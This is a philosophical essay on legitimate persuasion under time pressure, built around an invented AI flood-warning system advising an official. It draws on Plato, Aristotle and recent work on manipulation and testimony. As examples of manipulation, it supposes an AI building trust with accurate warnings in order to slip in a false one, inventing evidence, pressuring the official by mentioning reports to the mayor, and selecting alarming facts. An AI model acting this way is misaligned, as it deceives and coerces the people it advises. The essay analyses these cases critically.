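# Legitimate persuasion when there is no time for the full argument

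## Why a full justification may not fit the time available

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons or evidence that they can assess. This takes time, especially when the case is complicated. Philosophers since antiquity have discussed speakers who run out of time before they finish their argument. The same problem now arises with AI systems, which can produce in minutes an analysis that a person would need days to check. If the listener has to decide sooner, the system must offer something shorter, which may fairly represent the full argument or may influence the listener in some other way.

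Suppose that, after a week of rain, an official in a river town has five minutes to decide whether to evacuate the riverside district, because the buses must leave before water covers the only road out. An AI system has combined rainfall forecasts, river gauges and an old survey of the embankment, and has run thousands of simulated floods. It estimates a 40% chance that the river will come over the embankment tonight, and it recommends evacuation. A team of hydrologists would need several days to review the analysis. But moving frail people out of a nursing home is dangerous, and residents who leave for a flood that never comes may stay home next time.

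The town is invented, but forecasting of this kind exists. NASA (2026) describes a system that applies machine learning to satellite data to help meteorologists at the US National Weather Service forecast flash floods. Costa (2026) reports in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin* that the city is due to try out a system that could warn of floods 13 to 21 hours ahead. Unlike five minutes, that is enough time to telephone a second expert, but it is still too short for a review that takes days.

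The *full justification* for a conclusion is all the evidence and reasoning that support it, at the length needed to check it. In the flood case, this is the analysis with its data, code and assumptions. A *compressed argument* is what the speaker offers in place of the full justification because time is short. A *shortcut* is a particular way of making that replacement, such as giving one's word or picking two reasons out of forty.

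### Time, expertise and access

Besides lacking time, the official may lack the expertise to follow a full justification or access to the evidence behind it. Someone who has never studied hydraulics could have the analysis for a month and still be unable to tell whether it uses a sensible figure for how much the riverbed slows the water. As for access, a private firm may own the embankment survey and refuse to release it, or the only sign of a leak may be something a flood warden saw at noon. Even a hydrologist with a month to spare could not check that evidence.

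The remedy depends on whether the obstacle is time, expertise or access to evidence. If time is short, the town can split the decision, moving the nursing home now and ruling on the other streets in an hour. It can also have engineers test the forecasting model in the dry season, so that only tonight's inputs remain unchecked. Neither step helps an official who doesn't know enough hydraulics to follow the argument. That official needs an adviser who does, or an argument rebuilt from steps a layperson can follow. If a survey is being withheld, even an adviser can't assess it, so someone has to release it or go and inspect the embankment.

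Confusing a lack of time with secrecy leads to bad fixes. Publishing the model's code and raw data addresses a complaint about secrecy but doesn't help a person who has only five minutes. A speaker may also claim there is no time to explain when they are really unwilling to show the evidence. If so, the listener should keep asking for it after the emergency has passed.

### Plato and the water clock

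Plato's *Theaetetus* (Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation) discusses lack of time and lack of access together. Socrates uses an Athenian court as a counterexample to the proposal that knowledge is true opinion. He says that orators and lawyers persuade jurors without teaching them, and asks whether any teacher could be clever enough to teach jurors the truth about a robbery or an assault "in the short time allowed by the water-clock". Theaetetus, the young man he is questioning, thinks not. Socrates concludes that jurors who reach the correct verdict have a true opinion but no knowledge, so the two must be different.

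The clock was a pot with a small spout near its base. Young (1939), in *An Athenian Clepsydra*, describes one found in a well that the Athenians filled in around 400 BC. It holds two *choes* (a chous is a little over three litres) and emptied in about six minutes when tested. Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, lists the allowances for private suits. The first speech got ten choes if more than five thousand drachmas were at stake and five if the sum was under one thousand. In the smaller suits, the second speech got two. At Young's rate of three minutes per chous, these allowances come to thirty, fifteen and six minutes. An older estimate of four minutes or more per chous would make them at least a third longer. The official's five minutes are close to the time allowed for an Athenian rebuttal. In private suits, an attendant stopped the water while the clerk read out a law or an affidavit,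 so documents did not use up a speaker's time.

Even trials that carried the death penalty got only a single measured day. In Plato's *Apology* (in the first volume of *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1914), Socrates has just lost such a case and tells the jurors that they would have believed him if Athens, like some other cities, spread capital trials over several days. This is a defendant's guess about his own trial, and nobody could test it, but his reason applies well beyond his case. The jurors arrived with strong prejudices, which a short speech cannot easily remove. The length of a full justification therefore depends partly on the listener. An official who is sure that the embankment cannot fail needs a longer argument than one who watched it leak last winter.

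A full justification is also harder to give to a large audience. In Plato's *Gorgias* (W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation), Socrates concludes that the orator produces belief about right and wrong without instruction, since no speaker could teach so large a crowd such weighty things "in a short while". A teacher with one pupil can find out what the pupil has missed and go back over it, but an orator cannot do this for hundreds of jurors, nor can a system that sends one warning to a whole town.

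In the *Theaetetus* passage, Socrates mentions not only the short time but also that the jurors are judging by hearsay about things that one can know only by having seen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* treats these as two apparently incompatible explanations of the jurors' ignorance, since a longer trial would solve a lack of time but could not make the jurors eyewitnesses. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, credits the puzzle to the scholar Myles Burnyeat and argues that a careful reading resolves it. Socrates says that *some* things can be known only by sight, which implies that others can be known in other ways, just as "some illnesses are cured only by seeing a doctor" implies that others clear up without one. The remark about time then applies to whatever a juror could learn from a good teacher.

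This reading fits the flood case well because the decision depends on both kinds of fact. With several days, the official could find out whether the simulation results follow from their inputs. But even with more time, they would have to rely on the warden's word about whether water was seeping through the embankment at noon.

### What the listener contributes

Nawar also argues that, for Plato, seeing and learning can give knowledge because people who see or learn something get it right through their own capacities, even with a teacher's help. In Plato's *Meno*, for example, Socrates questions a slave about geometry and insists that the slave answer for himself. On this reading, being persuaded by an orator cannot give knowledge because the orator's skill produces the belief. Plato likens people persuaded this way to puppets.

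*Rational agency* is a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices by responding to reasons as they see and weigh them. Rational persuasion works through this capacity. Manipulation improperly uses the way a person forms beliefs, desires or feelings, though philosophers disagree about what makes the use improper.

A standard that accepted only what listeners work out for themselves would rule out almost every compressed argument, since the official cannot work out the forecast in five minutes. Plato applies that standard to knowledge, but not to every verdict. Socrates allows that jurors who reach the correct verdict were "rightly persuaded", even though they judged without knowledge. Like a juror, an official has to decide well, which requires less than knowing the hydrology. They can still judge for themselves how reliable the system has been, how tonight compares with the last flood,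 and how much risk to the nursing home's residents is worth accepting.

Whether the official orders an evacuation or refuses is a poor measure of how well the system argued. Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, distinguishes persuasion, a psychological effect, from persuasiveness, a quality of the argument that shows in how well it withstands rational opposition. Propaganda can persuade without this quality, and a good argument can fail because the listener is prejudiced or will not engage. Five minutes leave little time for the rational opposition that would help distinguish a strong argument from one that is merely effective.

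### Aristotle's short arguments

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle starts from listeners who cannot "follow a long chain of reasoning". His main concern is their limited training, which more time for the speech would not fix. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), he thinks that even a speaker with the most exact knowledge of the subject cannot teach a public audience. He may also have doubted that courts and assemblies are places for learning, since a learner has to trust the teacher, and people have little reason to trust the other side in a dispute.

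Aristotle's solution is to begin from what the audience already accepts and reach the conclusion in few steps. He calls a deductive argument of this kind, made in a public speech, an *enthymeme*. It can leave out a premise that everyone knows. In his example, a speaker can show that the athlete Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize just by saying that he won at Olympia, because the audience already knows that the Olympic prize is a crown.

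Many later readers defined an enthymeme as an argument with a missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this definition, since an enthymeme with every premise stated would still be an enthymeme. It treats brevity as a sign that the speaker has made the enthymeme well. The skill lies in choosing which premise to start from. The entry's supplement, *The Brevity of the Enthymeme*, gives the example of arguing that the Scythians have no flute players because they have no vines, which is so brief that it baffles people. The speaker could explain that flute playing needs lively parties, lively parties need drunken guests, and drunken guests need wine, but that is tedious. A better speaker starts from a premise closer to the conclusion.

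The official might hear that the river has passed its 1998 level and is still rising. If they remember that the riverside streets flooded in 1998, they can supply the missing premise. They can also reject it, perhaps because the town has raised the embankment since then. This kind of compression lets the official judge the argument for themselves, because they already have the information the speaker left out. It works much less well if they do not hold the unstated premise and would never guess it, for instance that the simulations assume the town's pumps will fail. An expert's best reasons often depend on such premises, so Aristotle's method covers only part of what an AI system has to compress.

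He also criticises earlier teachers of rhetoric for showing speakers how to talk "outside the subject", through slander or appeals to pity, and he complains of jurors who "surrender to one of the litigants without really judging". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a minimal standard in these remarks, that the audience should form a judgement about the question it has to decide. An official can meet that standard in five minutes, but would fail it by ordering the evacuation only because the system sounded confident.

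### Silence and selection

A cautious designer might prefer the system to say nothing until someone has reviewed its analysis, but if the official hears nothing in the five minutes, the residents stay where they are without anyone having argued that they should. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Aristotle blames people who defend what is true and just in court but lose because they fail to speak persuasively. That gives the system a reason to speak up, though not permission to use any method that works. An unreliable forecast could also crowd out the official's own better sense of the river, so a system with good reason to doubt its forecast should say so, and the official can use that information as well.

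Handing over the entire analysis does not avoid the difficulty either. The official will read the first page at most, so whoever decides what goes on that page is in effect writing a summary.

Any summary also involves choosing which facts to include. Suppose the chance of flooding is 40%, the river is rising faster than it did in 1998, the nearest upstream gauge stopped reporting at noon, and the system's last two warnings were false alarms. If there is time for only two of these facts, the first two favour evacuating and the last two favour waiting, though either summary would be true. The system can't settle the choice just by giving the most important facts, because their importance depends on whether the official has more to fear from an unnecessary evacuation or a flooded district. Picking facts at random would favour neither side, but would probably leave out something the official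 needs. The system therefore has to select, and it can do so to help the official decide or to get the decision it prefers.

With five minutes and an analysis that takes days to check, these are the main shortcuts open to it, alone or in combination:

- giving its word that the district should evacuate, with a stated level of confidence
- choosing a few true reasons from the many it has
- relying on cues, emotion or urgency, such as a photograph of the 1998 flood
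- fitting as many factual claims as it can into the time
- arguing against a second AI system in front of the official, who checks only the point that the opponent picks out, a version of what AI researchers call debate

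## What makes influence manipulative when reasons are left out

All five shortcuts leave out nearly all of the system's analysis, but that alone does not make them manipulative. If it did, the official could get no honest advice in five minutes, and a driver could get none from a passenger who has time only to shout. Philosophers disagree about what else separates a manipulative short answer from an honest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes two questions: how to tell manipulation from other influence, and when and why it is wrong. Answering the second requires some view of what manipulation is, so the definitions come first.

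### Bypassing reason

One simple proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A clear example is a subliminal message that makes people drink cola. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly works far less well than this, but if it did work this well, most people would call it manipulation. The proposal explains why, since the drinkers' reasoning plays no part in what they do.

Few manipulators can switch off their target's deliberation completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including nagging, guilt trips and exaggerating the advantages of an option, and none of them does this. But it would be too broad to count every influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulative. A graphic film about texting at the wheel may tell drivers nothing new, and a smart suit at a job interview is poor evidence of what the candidate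 is usually like, yet neither is obviously manipulative. Treating suitable emotions as part of reason would exclude the film, but it requires deciding which emotional appeals are suitable, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people often accept testimony because they think the source is credible, without consciously reasoning about it. If bypassing conscious deliberation is manipulation, then an official who takes a reliable system's word is being manipulated. Under a definition this strict, ordinary trust would count as manipulation, and so would nearly all compressed arguments.

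Other philosophers say that manipulation damages deliberation rather than bypassing it. In the encyclopedia's summary, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Suppose the system gets the official to evacuate by inventing a gauge reading. Even if evacuating is the right decision, the official is acting on a reason that does not exist. A short message that directs the official to real reasons does not interfere in this way. Anyone defending an account like Renzo's still has to specify which reasons count, since the reasons people recognise can differ from the ones they have.

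### Manipulators who rely on reasoning

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation need not bypass or subvert reasoning. In his election example, Jones is a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture in his speeches, though he is very sceptical that God exists. If this wins him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters without bypassing their reasoning. His plan depends on voters inferring from the quotations that he is like them and treating that as a reason to vote for him.

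A natural reply is that Jones engages the voters' reasoning but subverts it. Gorin answers with cases that fit the notion of subversion less and less well. In one, a ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, wants a scarce treatment that Dr Rasmussin thinks would be wasted on her. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her that 10% do not, and she turns it down. If subverting someone's reasoning means putting them in a state, such as panic, in which they cannot think properly, then Dr Rasmussin has not subverted hers, because he exploited a bias that she already had.

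Perhaps subverting Ms Jackson's reasoning means stopping it from serving her own aims, which the doctor at least does. Gorin then describes James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. Given what Jacques already believed, his reasoning worked as it should.

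Gorin's last two cases use only good reasons, because one can object that Jacques acted on a bad one. Candidate Green cares only about global warming, a priority that would lose her the election. She asks pollsters which other policies are popular, argues well for them, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. In *Trust Me*, someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving sensible advice and making true, easily checked claims. They have to leave the country before they can tell the lie, so the listener gets only two months of good advice. Gorin still thinks the advice was manipulative.

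Green's case is less decisive than it looks. Her voters reasoned well about the policies she discussed, but they seem to have lacked a *material fact* (one that could reasonably change their decision) about what she most wanted to do in office. *Trust Me* is harder to dismiss, because the planned lie is never told and the listener loses nothing by trusting. An AI system could follow the same plan. It might issue accurate warnings about small floods all winter so that the town will believe a false one in spring, and an inspector who checked each winter warning would find nothing wrong.

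### Hidden influence

Jones, Green and the doctor all have something to conceal, which suggests a different definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, or more fully as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Dr Rasmussin's choice of figure is an example. The definition also explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them, because they realise they did not understand their own motives at the time. Rational persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

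A lot of manipulation is open, however. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Klenk gives the example of the "roach motel", a website that makes cancelling a service so tiresome that customers give up, often while aware of what the company is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping or temptation is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation, because people who know about an influence can take it into account. This is plausible for flattery, which tends to become less effective once the target notices it, but not for the cancellation page, which is just as tiring for a customer who recognises the tactic.

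Klenk also has a moral objection. If exposing an influence stops it from being manipulation, the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to spot it, even though regulators should be looking at the people who use it.

On this definition, the flood system may leave out any number of reasons as long as it does not conceal how it is steering the official. It could say that it has forty considerations and is giving the two that changed its estimate most. But if it presents the two most alarming facts as the whole picture, the official cannot easily find this out within five minutes, so the shortage of time is one of the weaknesses the system exploits.

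### Trickery and mistakes

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters less to the choice. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is the standard example because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

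On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals. A system that overestimates the flood because of a data error, and passes on its estimate unaltered, therefore misinforms the official but does not manipulate them. Some other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, consider whether the belief or reason is actually faulty, regardless of what the speaker thinks of it.

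Trickery accounts explain well why misleading selection is manipulative. If the system reports how fast the river is rising without mentioning that the upstream gauge stopped working at noon, every word may be true, but the official will be more confident than the evidence warrants. A short summary is not a trick if it leaves the official about as worried as the full analysis would.

Pressure is the main difficulty for definitions of manipulation that require a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. Mark is clearly manipulating her, but he does not seem to be trying to give her either one. Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* has a broader definition, meant to cover such cases, in which manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake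 into someone's mental states or processes. Under pressure, the mistake is *akrasia*, or weakness of will, in which people do what they judge to be worse. A parent who buys a child a phone to stop the nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, fits this description.

Carola's case may not fit the mistake account. She could judge, correctly, that eating a bad lunch is better than letting her husband hurt himself. She would then have made no mistake, but Mark would still have manipulated her. Noggle (2026) sets out the account's main elements in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, which the Journal of Practical Ethics has paired with work by one of his critics, Shlomo Cohen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. He treats it as a cluster of features that come in degrees, and he does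 not think it is even typically bad, because it includes much of what people do to put one another at ease.

### Pressure

Mark's threat is an extreme version of a case that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described in a 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but agrees to take it for the sake of the relationship. The patient could have refused, but it would have been "awkward and difficult". On this view, rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation falls in between.

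Pressure fails as a complete definition of manipulation, because Ms Jackson felt no pressure from Dr Rasmussin. Most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Klenk reports that Kenton and colleagues combined the accounts in 2021 for AI systems that use language, counting an influence as manipulative if it bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them. Klenk objects that the combined definition is too broad wherever one of its parts is, and doesn't explain what the parts have in common. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition may be too broad, but argue that covering more cases makes for a safer design. That seems a reasonable trade-off for someone building a flood-warning system, although a system trained to avoid everything on the list might not say "trust me" when it should.

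In the flood case, the rising river puts the official under a great deal of pressure. A system that reports the river accurately adds none, even if it leaves out the full justification. It would add pressure if it remarked that it will send any refusal to the mayor. Recording refusals may be perfectly proper, but a system that mentions the record to get a yes is using the official's fear of losing their job to win agreement that ought to rest on the forecast.

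### Indifference to reasons

Manipulation may not require anyone to intend a trick. Website owners can use software that shows different versions of a page to different visitors and automatically keeps whichever version sells most. That version may contain a misleading button even though the owner only wanted sales and never thought about misleading anybody. Klenk uses this example to argue that manipulators are typically *indifferent*, in the sense that they aim to affect a person but do not choose their method out of a wish to reveal reasons to that person.

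Klenk can accept many of Gorin's cases because giving good reasons is sometimes an effective way to influence people. Candidate Green, for example, picked her policies from the polls and would have picked others if the polls had been different. The account also applies to machines, whether or not they have intentions, because we can ask what function a method of influence serves. If a recommendation system displays a video because it holds people's attention, the recommendation's function is not to show them a reason to watch.

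Two flood systems could therefore send the official the same two sentences, with only one of the systems being manipulative. This could happen if developers trained one system to write accurate and useful summaries and rewarded the other whenever officials obeyed it. The official would learn the same things from both messages, but on another night, if a frightening photograph would get more obedience than the facts, the second system would send the photograph.

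The interview suit is an awkward case for Klenk's account too. He uses it against a rival view because it influences people without looking like manipulation. But the candidate chose the suit for the impression it would make, and it is hard to see how an aim of revealing reasons explains that choice. Klenk admits that he needs to explain more fully what revealing reasons involves. He also sees a risk that generative AI will count as manipulative by definition, which would erase the difference between its legitimate and illegitimate uses.

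### Leaving things out for lack of time

Of these accounts, only the strict bypassing view makes it manipulative simply to leave out the full justification. The political theorist Alan Ware's 1981 account, as described in *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021), gives withheld information the most central place, treating it as an example of how a manipulator "structures" someone's alternatives. But Ware also requires that the person does not know, or does not understand, how this affects their choice. An official who knows that the system is withholding thirty-eight considerations for lack of time does understand this, at least in outline.

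Whether an omission is manipulative depends partly on the speaker's reason for it. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, discuss Claudia Mills's example of a politician who talks about jobs in a conservative district and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group. He tells neither audience about the policies it would dislike. Mills finds this acceptable, since nobody can cover every policy at every event. Mitchell and Douglas agree that limited time justifies concentrating on what the audience cares about most. But they point out that this politician leaves out things his listeners do care about, because mentioning them would lose him votes. The short speech looks the same whichever reason he has, but asking what he would have added with another ten minutes can reveal which it was.

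### When giving reasons is wrong

Mitchell and Douglas regard the politician's speeches as rational persuasion, and they think rational persuasion can still be wrong. They set out four conditions that are together sufficient for it: the speaker brings someone to adopt an attitude, does so only by giving reasons for it, succeeds because the person recognises those reasons, and intends all of this. By a reason they mean a fact that really does count in favour of the attitude, and the speaker has to state it explicitly. They keep the definition narrow so that nobody can dismiss their examples as disguised trickery.

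They then list five features that make other kinds of influence wrong: interfering with someone's autonomy, leading them into a mistake, treating them as less than an equal, harming them, and lacking the standing to influence them in that way. The politician plausibly misleads his audiences and treats them as less than equals. A speaker can also persuade someone of a falsehood using only true evidence.

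Standing raises a different problem, because the reasons given may be good and complete. In their example, Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, gives her excellent reasons for one choice before she has had a chance to think. Alice has spoken too early, and she doesn't know Bertha well enough to speak on such a matter at all. Speaking after Bertha has decided could be even worse, since it would imply that she made the wrong choice.

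The point about timing comes from Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). He argues that giving reasons can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on matters that are theirs to decide. People more often associate paternalism with bans and tricks.

Tsai's critics mostly dispute his explanation of what makes such persuasion wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that rational persuasion is not always respectful, but holds that the objectionable kind is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, Alice would do nothing wrong if Bertha welcomed her advice, however early it came. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve their beliefs. Galley (2026) argues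 in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that trying to change people's minds on moral questions by giving them reasons is an essential way of recognising their rational agency. A speaker who kept quiet for fear of seeming paternalistic could therefore be disrespectful too.

The official has asked for advice and has no time to think first, so there is little risk of repeating Alice's fault. Standing could still matter for the part of the decision that is the official's own, such as how much risk to the nursing home's residents to accept. If the system argues forcefully about that too, it can overstep even if its arguments are good.

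Mitchell and Douglas are describing *pro tanto* wrongs, which a strong enough opposing reason can justify. Manipulation may be like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Few philosophers would condemn this overall, but if manipulation is always a pro tanto wrong, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one is available. An emergency like the flood therefore gives the system less of an excuse than it might seem to, because five minutes is plenty of time for an honest summary.

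### Four tests

With no agreed definition, it may be more useful to have questions that one can ask about a particular message. The encyclopedia quotes Anne Barnhill to similar effect: for many practical purposes, it matters less to define manipulation than to find the feature that prompts the accusation and ask whether it is a problem. The accounts above suggest four questions:

- Would the influence survive disclosure of the method?
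- Does the short version support the conclusion for the same reasons as the long one?
- Would the listener accept it after hearing everything?
- Can the listener still question or refuse it?

The disclosure test comes almost directly from the literature. Alan Strudler wrote in 2005 that a chain of events is manipulative if it has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain", and Susser and colleagues define manipulation in a similar way. If Dr Rasmussin had told Ms Jackson that he chose the 10% figure to put her off, she would presumably have asked for the treatment again. *Trust Me* also fails the test, since nobody would go on trusting an adviser after learning about the planned lie. Mark's threat is harder to judge because it works even though he has disclosed everything. Failing the disclosure test is therefore strong evidence of manipulation, but passing it is only weak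 evidence that an influence involving pressure is not manipulative.

The same-reasons test is inferred from Renzo's remark about acting for the wrong reason and Keith Dowding's rule that persuaders should not appeal to reasons they do not accept themselves. No source states it in this form. Klenk suggests a similar check for AI systems, comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The invented gauge reading fails the same-reasons test even when evacuating is right.

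A plain appeal to trust is harder to judge. If the system says only "evacuate, my flood forecasts are usually right", the official acts on its track record, which is not among the hydrological reasons in the analysis. A strict reading of the test would therefore rule out all testimony. Under a more sensible reading, the system's word can stand in for its reasons as long as those reasons led it to speak. Every piece of advice in *Trust Me* would still pass, because each is sound on its own and the manipulation lies in the plan behind them.

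The full-hearing test is partly borrowed from Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), which asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's "putative will", meaning what they would have decided without it. That baseline does not suit the flood, because an accurate forecast that changes the mind of an official who meant to stay put also goes against their putative will. Only Goodin's requirement of deception keeps the forecast from counting as manipulative. It is better to ask what the official would think after hearing the whole case, but that change is an inference, not something Goodin proposed.

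Manipulation can pass this test when it helps the person being manipulated. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She might well endorse the result after hearing everything, yet it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help. The test therefore has to cover the message as well as the conclusion. After reading the full analysis, the official would still have to consider the short version a fair account of it. Unlike most questions about what someone would have thought, this one can be tested. In the dry season, a town could give officials the complete analysis of an earlier flood and ask whether the warning they got at the time had misled them.

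The part of the test about being able to refuse comes from the pressure accounts, which look at how hard an influence is to resist. The part about being able to ask questions is more of an inference, although Susser and colleagues describe persuasion as offering reasons that people can think about and evaluate, which is difficult if they cannot ask anything. By this test, the remark about reporting refusals to the mayor is a bad sign, and so is a warning that leaves no time for questions when the system could have sent it an hour earlier.

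Ms Jackson's case shows that the freedom to refuse can be worth little. She could question the doctor and turn the treatment down, but she did not know there was another figure to ask about. Gorin adds that her refusal was not real, because the doctor had already decided not to treat her. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, which criticises the view of Susser and colleagues, goes further and argues that someone can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated.

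Jacques is a hard case for all four tests. Suppose that he knows about the inheritance, hears the best replies to his cousin James's arguments, could walk away at any time, and is convinced anyway. James's arguments then pass every test. Gorin concludes that James has manipulated him, and Klenk's account implies the same, because James chose the arguments for what they would make Jacques do. One could also say that James has done something terrible that is not manipulation. Either way, the fault is in what James wants, and nobody could find it by examining his arguments. To look for such a fault in an AI system, one would examine what its developers rewarded in training, which an official with five minutes cannot do.

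## Asking to be believed: testimony and stated confidence

The flood system's quickest option is to tell the official that the river will probably come over the embankment, without explaining the hydrology. This is *testimony*, which means telling someone something so that they will believe it on the speaker's word. The official then has only the claim, the fact that this system made it, and whatever they already know about the system and the river.

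People know even their own dates of birth from what others have told them. David Hume called reasoning from testimony "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than any other, in a passage Gelfert (2018) quotes in *Testimony*. As Gelfert points out, philosophers mostly agree that people can learn from what others tell them, but they disagree about how this works and when it is reasonable.

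### Evidence first, or trust by default

Philosophers who follow Hume hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker's testimony reliable before believing it, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference.

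The broadest version of the view that listeners need evidence before believing a speaker requires evidence that people in general tell the truth. Nobody could collect that evidence, because checking Alice's reports against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's either goes round in a circle or never ends, and few people can personally confirm much of history or medicine. It would not help much anyway, since a friend can be reliable about their own taste in music and unreliable about politics. Elizabeth Fricker therefore requires only evidence that this speaker is reliable about this subject on this occasion. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel has almost no evidence of that kind, and still seems entitled to follow the directions. A three-year-old has even less evidence but still learns from their parents.

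Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, and more recently C. A. J. Coady hold instead that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. Reid compares testimony with perception, which people rely on without first proving that it works. He thinks human nature supports trusting testimony, because people tend to tell the truth and to believe each other, and have some sense of when to distrust a speaker.

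Fricker objects that this would make it reasonable to believe an anonymous blogger. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader who knows nothing about aliens has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but also has no reason to believe it, and believing it would seem foolish.

A flood-warning system that the town installed last week is closer to the notebook than to the stranger in the street. Reid's default rests on a tendency to honesty that he finds in people, but an AI system's tendencies come from its training, and the official can't just assume that its developers trained it to be accurate. After a year of warnings, the official has the kind of local evidence that Fricker wants. Lackey's own view lies between Reid's and Fricker's. The speaker must be reliable, but the listener needs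 only enough evidence to make relying on the speaker reasonable. That suits someone with five minutes, who may have read a page about the system's past performance but could not defend the system against a determined sceptic.

John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that laypeople depend on experts even more deeply than this, because they don't have the experts' reasons and could not assess them. He concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself" (quoted in Lackey 2018, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*), and he described this trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agrees that laypeople usually lack the expert's reasons but denies that their trust has to be blind. An official can have good grounds for thinking that the system's reasons are sound without knowing why it predicts a flood.

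### Who answers for the claim

Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that a speaker who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a reason to believe it that is unlike ordinary evidence. A fingerprint is evidence that somebody visited a shop whether or not they meant to leave it, but a speaker can only give an assurance intentionally. Moran thinks that judging speakers only by evidence of their reliability, as we would a river gauge, misses what people do when they tell each other things.

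*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) treats telling someone something as inviting them to trust you. Suppose a woman tells a man who needs the time that it is noon. She can't complain if he doubts her because he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post, but he slights her if he gives her word no weight at all. Someone who merely overheard her could ignore what she said without slighting her, because she hadn't invited that person to trust her. The invitation also entitles the man to require a reason from her if someone later challenges his belief, and if she can't give one, she has misled him. Hinchman notes that people sometimes hint at a thing instead of telling it to avoid this obligation.

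The main objection is that someone who overhears an assurance seems to have equally good grounds for believing it. Suppose a friend tells you the ice cream shop is open while a stranger called Evelyn eavesdrops. Only you received the assurance, but Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging who is telling the truth. The objection seems right about how likely the claim is to be true. However, only you have someone to go back to if the shop turns out to be shut. That matters a good deal to an official who orders an evacuation on someone else's word.

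Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that no machine can give this kind of assurance. They start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make that commitment, and most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot be held responsible. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines cannot testify, and that their outputs give people no reason to believe anything unless one or more people accept responsibility for them. In their view, machines cannot be responsible because holding someone responsible involves ideas such as remorse and punishment. They think these ideas make no sense for a thing without an expressive face and body, such as a machine that looks like a filing cabinet. Their larger argument does not depend on this explanation, so anyone who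 denies for other reasons that machines can be responsible should reach the same conclusion.

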